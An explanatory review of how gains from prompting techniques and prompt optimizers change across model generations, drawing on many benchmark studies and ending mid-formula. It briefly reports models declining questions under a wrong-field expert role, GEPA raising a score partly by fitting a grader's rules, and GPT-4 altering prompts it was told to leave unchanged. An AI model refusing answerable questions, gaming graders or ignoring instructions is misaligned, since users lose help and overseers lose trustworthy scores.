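Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, shows how large the distortion can be. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer without reasoning. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions. Someone who saw only the 2.7-point gain could wrongly conclude that reasoning hardly matters for such a strong model.

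The 2.7-point figure measures how much a user can gain by adding a request for reasoning to a prompt that asks only for an answer. The 16.0-point figure is closer to the contribution of the written reasoning itself. If an older model reasons only on request and a newer one reasons without being asked, the request can lose almost all its value even though reasoning helps the newer model as much or more.

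### Correcting for the share of long answers

A simple model of what happens in the requested baseline makes it possible to estimate one gain from the other. Call a model's accuracy C with chain-of-thought prompting, F with forced answers and Q with requested answers, and let w be the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then:

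Q = wC + (1 − w)F

C − Q = (1 − w)(C − F)

The gain over the requested baseline is the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by 1 − w. For Qwen4-Max on the 398 questions, that gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 the researchers measured. Measuring w requires only the lengths of the answers, not an answer key. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller set of 100 questions per benchmark.

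| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Estimate from 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correction works less well for ranking models by how much they gain. The 29 open-weight models form 406 pairs. On MATH-500, the order of 84 pairs depended on whether the baseline was forced or requested, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when correct answers in the wrong format still counted.

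On HotpotQA the correction failed. The typical model gained only 0.7 points from reasoning, so small differences could change the models' order. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning. With the usual 16-token limit, only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step, since many were just long names. Raising the limit to 64 tokens excluded most of the answers that contained one. The estimate for Qwen4-Max in the table looks fine only because the model rarely wrote long answers on this benchmark and the two gains were already nearly equal.

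### Who gains more depends on the baseline

Switching from one baseline to the other changed which model gained more in about a fifth of model pairs: 20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA. Some of these reversals involved small differences, but of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points with both baselines, 50 changed order. Changing the template had much less effect.

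The baseline also affects whether reasoning looks like a substitute for a better model or a complement to one. Ariel and colleagues compared each model's gain from reasoning with its accuracy in the same baseline, using different templates for the two measurements so that shared random error could not create a correlation. On MATH-500, 10 points more baseline accuracy went with a gain about 10.7 points larger when answers were forced, but only 0.3 points larger when they were requested. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain was about 8 points larger with forced answers and 3 points larger with requested ones. On GSM8K, it was 3.4 points larger with forced answers and 3.2 points smaller with requested ones. Neither GSM8K slope was clearly different from zero, but the two slopes were clearly different from each other.

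So the 2022 claim that stronger models gain more holds in much of this group if the baseline prevents reasoning, and weakens or disappears if it doesn't. A check against the Epoch Capabilities Index gave a similar but less certain result. Gains rose with capability under both baselines, but less steeply under the requested baseline, which doesn't prevent reasoning. The difference in slope was clear only on BIG-Bench Hard.

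Parameter count predicts the gain from chain-of-thought prompting less reliably than it did in 2022. Ariel and colleagues compared models of different sizes within eight series. On MATH-500, gains rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting rarely harmed the smallest models, contrary to the claim that it harms small models. Depending on the benchmark and baseline, the smallest model lost accuracy in zero to three of the eight series.

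The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Qwen4-Max, the strongest model, already scored 83.9% on the smaller MATH-500 set when forced to answer at once. Reasoning added 15.0 points, compared with a median gain of 43.6 points for the open-weight models on the full set. But it removed about nine tenths of Qwen4-Max's remaining errors, a larger share than the roughly seven tenths implied by the open-weight models' median scores of 22.3% without reasoning and 77.2% with it.

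Reasoning in the baseline can also distort the measured effect of other techniques. Ariel and colleagues tested five-shot prompting by putting five solved questions, with bare answers, before the real one. On GSM8K, this lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the prompt requested an answer and raised it by 2.87 points when the software forced one. The bare answers led the models to stop writing out their working, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples may have helped a little in themselves, but they removed the reasoning, which had been helping more.

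Using the wrong baseline can lead an organisation to choose the wrong models for step-by-step reasoning. Suppose it can use such reasoning for a third of its models and wants to pick the ones that benefit most. If it will otherwise request bare answers but measures the benefit against forced answers, it gives up an extra 8.80 points per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.08 on MATH-500. Ariel and colleagues suggest measuring gains under the conditions of actual use, or splitting the trial between both baselines if those conditions are unknown.

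The forced baseline is also flawed, because starting a reply for the model can change how it answers even when it wasn't going to reason. One Qwen model that rarely wrote any working on MATH-500 scored 36.2% when asked for an answer and 50.7% when the software began the answer for it. The 16.0 points for Qwen4-Max may partly reflect the same effect. The experiment also used only English questions and a single answer format.

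### Switching built-in reasoning on

Many recent models have a reasoning mode (often labelled "thinking") that users or developers can turn on or off. Comparing a model with the mode on and off is cleaner than comparing an old model with a new one, because the weights stay the same. *ReasonLab*, whose tests of prompting techniques found gains of about 4 points, also measured the effect of this mode on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.20% to 73.94%, a gain of 12.74 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.10 points, from 68.11% to 70.22%.

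*ReasonLab* checked the logs to confirm that neither model used reasoning tokens with the mode off. This check matters because GPT-5 kept reasoning on 18.2% of questions after the same instruction, so its apparent gain of 16.86 points does not measure the difference between reasoning and no reasoning. But the logs only count tokens in a separate reasoning channel, and a model can also write its working in the visible answer. If Claude Sonnet 4 did this more than GPT-5.4, that would help explain why turning the mode on added so little. *ReasonLab* also raises the possibility that some models do part of the reasoning implicitly while producing a direct answer. A forced baseline could help separate visible working from implicit reasoning.

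Raising the limit on a model's reasoning had much less effect than turning reasoning on. An increase from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across four models, which used only 7% to 20% of the larger limit on average. The questions were multiple-choice, and models may make more use of extra reasoning on longer tasks such as playing a game.

Asking models to think step by step made no measurable difference when their built-in reasoning was already on. In *ReasonLab*, the request raised the average score of eight models without reasoning from 48.27% to 52.68%. Four models with reasoning on scored 70.84% with a direct prompt and 70.69% with the request. The request therefore narrowed the reasoning models' lead from 22.6 points to 18.0. It partly substituted for built-in reasoning, but closed only about a fifth of the gap. The two groups also differed in size, age and maker,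 so reasoning training alone does not explain the gap.

On easier mathematics, a prompt can recover much more. Ariel and colleagues ran eight open-weight models with their reasoning modes on and off. With the mode off, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised their average GSM8K score from 56.6% to 95.5%. Turning the mode on gave only 84.6%. On MATH-500, the prompt gave 90.2% and the reasoning mode 85.5%. Much of the reasoning mode's shortfall came from a few models that reached the limit of 30,720 output tokens before finishing, which counted as a wrong answer. With the mode on, the other models came close to the prompted score on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500. Seven of the eight models were Qwen models, so the result may not apply to other makers' reasoning modes.

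This comparison is becoming impossible to make with the newest commercial models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Testers can still ask these models for only an answer, but the models may reason before giving it.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

People do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether models also do worse at such tasks when they reason step by step. In one task, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them. Psychologists have found that people can often do this without being able to explain how, and that trying to state the rules can make them worse at it.

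Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this task from 87.5% to 64.4%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy instead rose slightly, from 65.9% to 67.7%. The smallest models lost only about 2 points, but their direct answers were already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not drop as far as the stronger models' could.

Verbal reasoning also made all six vision models that Liu and colleagues tested worse at recognising a face among others that fit the same description. In a third task, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, and reasoning made them take up to 331% more rounds of practice. Reasoning probably hurt in these two tasks because language captures fine visual differences poorly and tends to favour broad rules over exceptions.

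Step-by-step reasoning did not cause the same large losses for models on three other tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. On one of them, models had to weigh many written facts about a set of options, and they did better with reasoning, probably because they can keep far more text available than a person can hold in memory. The version published in 2025 by Liu and colleagues describes the effects on the three tasks as mixed.

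The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o answering directly and the reasoning model o1-preview on the string task. These are different models, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. It scored models on the "warm restraint" of their replies, and reasoning models appeared to do much worse than separately trained chat models. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none did significantly worse with it on, and three did better. GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points is therefore better evidence that reasoning interferes with the string task.

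Step-by-step reasoning also has mixed effects in newer reasoning models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Turning on thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at the palindrome task and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. The likely cause is that these models already did well on the tasks, so the extra text mainly gave them more chances to get the format wrong. On commonsense questions, *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped when a model had to reconsider a literal reading because of the social situation, but hurt on some trick questions where its first answer had been right.

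Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers, but this alone doesn't show that it causes them. Ariel and colleagues found that models are more likely to write long answers to harder questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. Limiting the length of the reasoning is a better test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) capped the number of thinking tokens on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models that reasoned at length tended to fail, and the cap reduced these failures, so at least some of the errors came from the extra reasoning.

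## Examples, roles, rules and automatically optimized prompts

Apart from requests for reasoning, the best-known prompting techniques are worked examples, roles and rules. Worked examples, also called few-shot prompting, show a model the form of answer the user wants. They can also convey facts about the task, such as whether a date-formatting function should put the day or the month first. A role, such as "You are an experienced tax adviser", mainly sets the style and level of the reply. Rules forbid mistakes that a model has made before. An automatic prompt optimizer is a program that tries many prompts on sample tasks and keeps the one that scores best, so its prompts can use any of these techniques.

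All of these techniques mix wording with information about the task. A better model may not need a firm phrase to stop it rambling, but the prompt still has to specify which date format a customer's database expects. If that distinction is right, wording should matter less as models improve, while task information should stay about as useful.

### Five kinds of prompt on three pairs of coding models

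Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared an older and a newer model from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models. The models had to write 218 Python functions taken from real projects. Each model received a plain request and four more elaborate prompts:

- Few-shot prompting added two examples of the function's input and output.
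- Chain-of-thought prompting asked for a step-by-step explanation.
- Contrastive chain-of-thought prompting added correct explanations and faulty ones, which the researchers made by shuffling the names and numbers in correct explanations.
- An adapted form of "program-of-thought" prompting told the model to express its reasoning steps in code.

The researchers ran every prompt three times, which produced 19,620 replies. For 23 tasks, at least one reply contained no usable code, so they dropped those tasks and ran software tests on the other 195. The table shows the share of tasks passed, averaged over the three runs.

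| Model | Plain request | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 43.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9% | 34.9% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 39.7% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | 38.5% | 38.1% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Large | 40.7% | 45.5% | 39.1% | 45.6% | 39.0% |

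Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the newer GPT model gains less from these techniques, while Qwen models continue to gain. The few-shot results fit their conclusion about GPT. Examples added 4.3 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score but only 1.2 to GPT-4o's, so GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher when both had examples. Contrastive examples, however, helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Few-shot and contrastive examples each lowered the older Qwen model's score by about 2 points but raised the newer one's. In this pair, examples helped only after the upgrade, so they complemented the better model. The two Qwen models are the same size, whereas the newer Mistral model has 123 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion.

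All of these effects are small. Two percentage points is about four of the 195 tasks, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The study partly repeated an earlier experiment by Khojah and colleagues, in which GPT-4o passed 51.6% of the same tasks with few-shot prompting, 8 points more than in the repeat. Examples added 3.9 points in the earlier experiment, nearly as much as they added to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the repeat. With that figure, the decline in the gain from examples between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o would almost disappear.

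All six models are also old by now. The newest dates from 2024, and none of them is a reasoning model.

Khojah and colleagues also tried giving the model a role, naming the software packages it could use, and supplying the function's signature (its name and inputs). Only the signature and the examples had a clear effect on correctness. Both give the model information that the function's description may leave out.

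### Roles, and how often an answer must be right

Giving a chatbot an expert role is common advice, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged it. The fourth report in Wharton's Prompting Science series tested whether roles make answers more accurate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers gave six models nearly 200 doctoral-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Different prompts told the model to act as an expert in the question's subject, an expert in another subject, a layperson or a child.

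Expert roles did not consistently improve results over having no role, even when the expertise matched the question. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Telling the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When the role was an expert in the wrong field, some models declined to answer because they lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

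The magazine quotes Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, as saying that roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first appeared. The experiment doesn't show that roles have become less useful, because it didn't run the same test on a series of older and newer models. Older results were also mixed. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that expert roles could help with questions in the matching subject but made overall performance worse. Meincke still considers roles very useful for setting the tone and presentation of a reply, which accuracy tests don't measure.

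The measured effect of any such prompt also depends on how often the model must be right to pass the test. In the first Wharton report, Meincke and colleagues found that removing an instruction about answer format lowered scores. But under their strictest standard, which required a correct answer in all 100 attempts, most prompts left the models barely above guessing. A tester using only that standard could miss a difference that matters to someone who asks several times and takes the most common answer.

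### Rules that helped GPT-4o and not GPT-5

A rule written to prevent one model's mistakes may cause new mistakes in its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* reports a possible case, which it calls the "Prompting Inversion". The paper tested a prompt that told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine, show each step, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense. It compared this prompt with a plain request and a simple request for step-by-step reasoning, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

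| Model | Questions | Plain request | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o sometimes adds plausible assumptions, which the rules prevent, while GPT-5 takes the rules too literally. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With the simple prompt, GPT-5 took this to mean twice as old, as the problem's writer intended. With the rules, it added two years to the first phone's age, making the second phone three years old.

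This is weak evidence for a general pattern. GPT-4o's advantage with the rules, 97% against 93%, comes from four questions in a single run. GPT-5's disadvantage on the full test is 31 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance, but GPT-4o was not run on the full test. GPT-5 also had almost no room to improve on the 100 shared questions. On the full test, it scored 94.00% with both the rules prompt and the plain request, so the rules only cancelled the benefit of asking for steps.

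The published examples raise further doubts. One supposedly shows the rules correcting GPT-4o on a problem about weekly sprints, but the step-by-step prompt had already produced the right answer, 540 metres. Another problem is to find the next number after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The numbers rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next is 17. GPT-4o gave that answer with the simple prompt, but the answer key lists 18. The paper also identifies its GPT-5 as a preview version from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

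### How GEPA writes a prompt

People usually write rules after seeing a model fail, and an optimizer can automate this. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is one of the most widely tested optimizers. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it to learn from written feedback as well as from scores. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of sample tasks, a way to score the answers and a limit on the number of attempts. GEPA then works as follows:

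1. It divides the sample tasks into a practice set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every task in the selection set.
2. It chooses a prompt to improve. For each selection task, it finds the prompts with the highest score so far, then picks one of these at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks.
3. It runs the chosen prompt on a few practice tasks and collects the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program.
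4. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same practice tasks. If the average score rises, it scores the new version on the selection set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards it.
6. When the attempts run out, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Always improving the prompt with the best average score could leave the search stuck on one approach. To avoid this, step 2 keeps prompts that do unusually well on a few tasks, since they may contain a lesson that the top-scoring prompt lacks. GEPA can also merge two prompts from the pool. It searches for a prompt that will work on future tasks, unlike methods that search for a better answer to one task.

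One starting prompt was a single sentence telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA turned it into more than a page of instructions. The new prompt tells the model to search for what the first search missed and not to rephrase the original question. It gives an example in which the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region. Much of the added text describes how the larger system works, which the original sentence left out.

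Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on two small models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. They report an overall gain of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer. These results show that optimization can work, but they don't show whether it helps stronger models less.

### Gains on weaker and stronger models

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and five other optimizers on eight models. Every model started with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, along with the position and a list of legal moves. They optimized the prompts on 559 puzzles and scored them on another 559, repeating each combination three times.

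| Model | Plain request | With GEPA | With its best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.2% | 32.7% |

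The gain does not rise or fall steadily with model strength. The weakest model and the two strongest showed no clear gain, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which ranked just below those two, gained 7.6 points and overtook both. The final column slightly overstates the benefit of optimization because it shows the best result from up to six optimizers, chosen by test score. Lesort and colleagues also did not correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons. But four optimizers each added more than 6 points to Flash Lite's score, so its gain is unlikely to be luck.

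Built-in reasoning may explain part of the pattern. With the plain request, Luna and Muse Spark wrote about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move. The models that gained wrote 15 or fewer, except Jev, which chose from the list of legal moves. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave short answers and did not clearly gain. One optimizer that only adds solved examples cut Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Ariel and colleagues saw a smaller drop on school mathematics, where bare solved examples led models to stop writing out their working.

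Optimizing the prompt helped less than using a much better model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers used to write the new prompts, solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the plain request. The best optimizer closed about a quarter of the gap between Flash Lite and Flash. Flash also ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the remaining gap is not purely a difference between models. A buyer might still prefer Flash Lite, since Flash cost about 54 times as much per call with the plain request.

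The optimizers produced some general advice and some that suited only one model. Lesort and colleagues gave each model prompts optimized for the others. Of 49 swaps, 31 raised the average score and 16 lowered it. The prompt written for Jev, one of the weakest models, improved all seven of the others and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score to 17.6%, higher than any prompt optimized for DeepSeek itself. The prompt that improved Flash Lite so much lowered the scores of five of the other seven models.

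Correcting a single recurring mistake can also produce a large gain. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested small models that had to send each question to the right department and reject irrelevant ones. Granite 4 Tiny rejected too many valid questions, and an optimized prompt raised its score by 28.8 points. Qwen3.5 2B already balanced accepting and rejecting questions well, so it gained nothing. In METR's terms, Granite's failures were largely spurious. A better model would benefit less from optimization here if it no longer rejected too many valid questions, regardless of its other abilities.

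Optimization can still help a very strong model. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) report that GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial-analysis task by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two scores they print, 0.70 and 0.89, differ by 0.19. On the same task, GEPA changed the score of qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, by only 0.002, and none of four optimizers gave that model a significant gain.

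Part of GPT-6's gain came from some of the grader's scoring rules, which GEPA inferred from feedback on failed answers and added to the prompt. These included a fixed template for summaries. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the 0.14 gain to these rules and the rest to better instructions. The template is useful task information if the real readers of the summaries want it too, but if only the grader rewards it, the higher score is misleading. The test had just 20 examples, too few to show that stronger models gain more from optimization, but it is some evidence that they can still benefit from it.

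Optimizers can also make prompts worse. One of Yang and Li's methods began by adding rules chosen to fit a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. On the financial task, some of its runs ended with scores of about 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the prompt it had started from. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2, found that the same kind of edit could help with some types of task and harm others. An organisation should therefore compare an optimized prompt with the original on fresh tasks before using it.

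### Rankings after each model gets its own prompt

Public leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt, so optimizing the prompt for each model could change which one ranks first. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework from Stanford University. The study compared HELM's standard prompt, which did not ask for reasoning, with four alternatives, two of which came from optimizers.

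| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

Better prompts narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest models' average scores from 23.1 points to 12.8, and o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained least. The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On one that requires medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 0.6 with the best prompts. On the GPQA science questions, however, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

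Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step. This raised the average score across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimizers raised it only to 66.3%. The lead therefore shrank mostly because o3 Mini reasons without being asked. Aali and colleagues also chose each model's best prompt by its test score, which slightly inflates every gain.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes in ranking among five unnamed models from 2024. They optimized the instructions separately for each model on eight datasets, five of them from the software company SAP's own business. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimization averaged 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the order stayed the same, 0 means the two orders are unrelated and −1 means the order reversed. Roughly four of the ten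 pairs of models swapped places on a typical dataset.

Rankings barely moved when models had to sort users' requests into three categories, which they already did well, but on GSM8K an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place. With only five models, a few swaps between close scores can change tau a lot, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimization to see how much the result varied. They also tested no reasoning models.

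Uneven prompting effort can distort a ranking even more. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. Every model in the study, including the one that came last with default prompts, ranked first when it had its best prompt and the others had their worst. One model rose from fifth place to third when it had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults.

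### What developers now leave out

Developers have started to shorten the prompts in their own products. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt, or standing instructions, from its coding agent Claude Code for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to staff member Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026). The company found no measurable loss on its coding tests.

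Many of the deleted instructions were meant to prevent mistakes that an older model made. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default and never to write long ones, because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. That rule was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for complicated code that needed explaining. It could also conflict with a user's instructions, and the model had to work out which to follow. The new prompt tells Claude to match the style of the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

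Anthropic has also changed its advice on examples. It used to recommend showing Claude how to use each tool, but now finds that examples narrow what the newest models try, and suggests making the tool itself clearer instead. For instance, if a to-do list tool offers only the statuses "pending", "in progress" and "completed", those options already hint at how to use it. The software developer Simon Willison published an edited transcript of a discussion with Claude Code staff, and lists the same advice among the discussion's main points. He also notes that long lists of things not to do can make the newest models' work worse.

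This is a developer's report on its own product, and it gives no scores. It compares long and short prompts only on the newest models. Testing whether model improvements substitute for prompting would also require measuring how much older models lose from the same cut. The finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on how sensitive Anthropic's tests are. Anthropic moved some of the instructions instead of deleting them. Guidance on reviewing and checking code is now in separate files that Claude opens when it needs them, and instructions for using tools are in the tools' own descriptions.

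Anthropic still recommends writing down what is particular to a project or team. It advises users to devote most of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions they can add to a project, to "gotchas", such as an unusual decision to keep all type definitions in one file. Users can leave out anything Claude could learn from the project's files, so an agent with access to those files needs less task information in its prompt than a chatbot without that access. Separate files can record a team's opinions and preferred ways of working, and a list of criteria can describe what the team considers good design. Anthropic also advises developers who build their own agents to spend a lot of time on the system prompt, since that is where they describe the product the model is part of.

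## How people change their prompts when the model improves

Anthropic could shorten Claude Code's standing instructions because it had tests to show whether the results got worse. Most people have no such tests. They learn what a new model can do by making a request, looking at the result and trying again. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of an upgrade's benefit comes from such adjustment. The experiment used image generators in December 2023, so its figures may not apply to today's chatbots. But it separated the effect of a better model from the effect of better prompts, which few studies of real users do.

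### Copying a picture with an old model and a new one

Each of the 1,893 participants had to reproduce one of 15 target images, such as a photograph of a woman holding a shopping basket. They had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. The model kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8.

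The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions, without saying which:

- DALL-E 2, an older model from OpenAI.
- DALL-E 3, its successor, with a hidden instruction to use the prompt exactly as written.
- DALL-E 3 as OpenAI normally supplied it, with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt before the image model received it.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and comparing each one with the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and measured how closely the two images' lists matched. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

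Participants using DALL-E 3 without the deliberate rewriting scored on average 0.0164 higher, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, than those using DALL-E 2. Their prompts were 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

The new model's lead also grew with practice, from about 0.013 on the first attempt to 0.022 on the tenth, based on a line fitted to the results. This is only moderate evidence that practice helps users of the better model more, because the improvement from first attempt to best attempt did not differ consistently between the models.

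### Replaying the old prompts on the new model

Several months later, Jahani and colleagues sent the prompts from both groups to both models. Running the old model's prompts on the new model shows how much people would have gained by upgrading without changing their prompts, which the researchers call the model effect. The prompting effect is the further gain from using prompts written with the new model.

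The table shows the average scores relative to old prompts on the old model.

| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written with DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written with DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 | 0.0144 |
| Gain from the new prompts | 0.0020 | 0.0079 | about 0.006 |

Of the total gain of 0.0164, the model effect accounts for 0.0084 and the prompting effect for 0.0079 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Jahani and colleagues therefore attribute about half of the improvement to each. When the images are scored in other ways, the prompting share ranges from 45% to 56%.

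The split is even only if the model changes first. If the prompts change first, they add 0.0020 on the old model, which is not distinguishable from zero, and switching to the new model then adds 0.0144. In that order, prompting accounts for about 12% of the improvement and the model for about 88%. Jahani and colleagues report the 0.0020 but do not calculate this second split, which follows from their figures by subtraction.

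An organisation that upgrades to the new model but keeps its old prompts gains 0.0084. It can gain nearly as much again by changing its prompts, though the same changes would bring almost no improvement on the old model.

The new prompts and the better model are complements, because the prompts add about 0.006 more on the better model than on the weaker one (the interaction effect). For example, one participant asked for a square tilted at 35 degrees, with red lines on its upper left and blue lines on its lower right, and such details help only if the model can draw them.

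The paper gives no margin of error for the interaction, but one can be estimated roughly. The significance level of the model effect implies a standard error below 0.0015. If the new model's gain on the new prompts is estimated about as precisely, the 95% interval for the interaction is roughly 0.002 to 0.010, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The size of the prompting effect is less certain because the estimate is based on comparing prompts from different people. Participants did not know which model they had, so they could not have adapted their first prompt to it. If adaptation explains all of the later growth in the new model's lead, it added about 0.0045 per attempt on average, compared with the estimate of 0.0079. The two figures are compatible given the margins of error, but some of the 0.0079 may reflect chance differences between the groups.

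### Why automatic rewriting lost much of the gain

When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, participants using DALL-E 3 beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069. The rewriting removed 58% of the upgrade's benefit (95% interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Such changes make it harder to copy a particular picture, though they might make the result of a vague request more attractive.

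GPT-4 received the participant's words but not the target image, and nothing checked whether its version worked better. Prompt optimizers such as GEPA include such a check by scoring each new prompt on sample tasks. Jahani and colleagues also gave the targets to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and asked it to write the prompts. On the target easiest for both people and GPT-4V, its prompts averaged 0.944, compared with 0.892 for the participants'. The rewriting system probably failed because it lacked information about the goal, not because software cannot write a good image prompt.

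GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts it had a hidden instruction to leave alone, though the changes were usually smaller. If those changes also did harm, both the benefit of DALL-E 3 and the harm from rewriting are larger than the experiment measured.

### What the formal model predicts about effort

Jahani and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why people would work harder on their prompts after an upgrade. It gives the quality of the result as

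quality = 1 − exp(−θsx)

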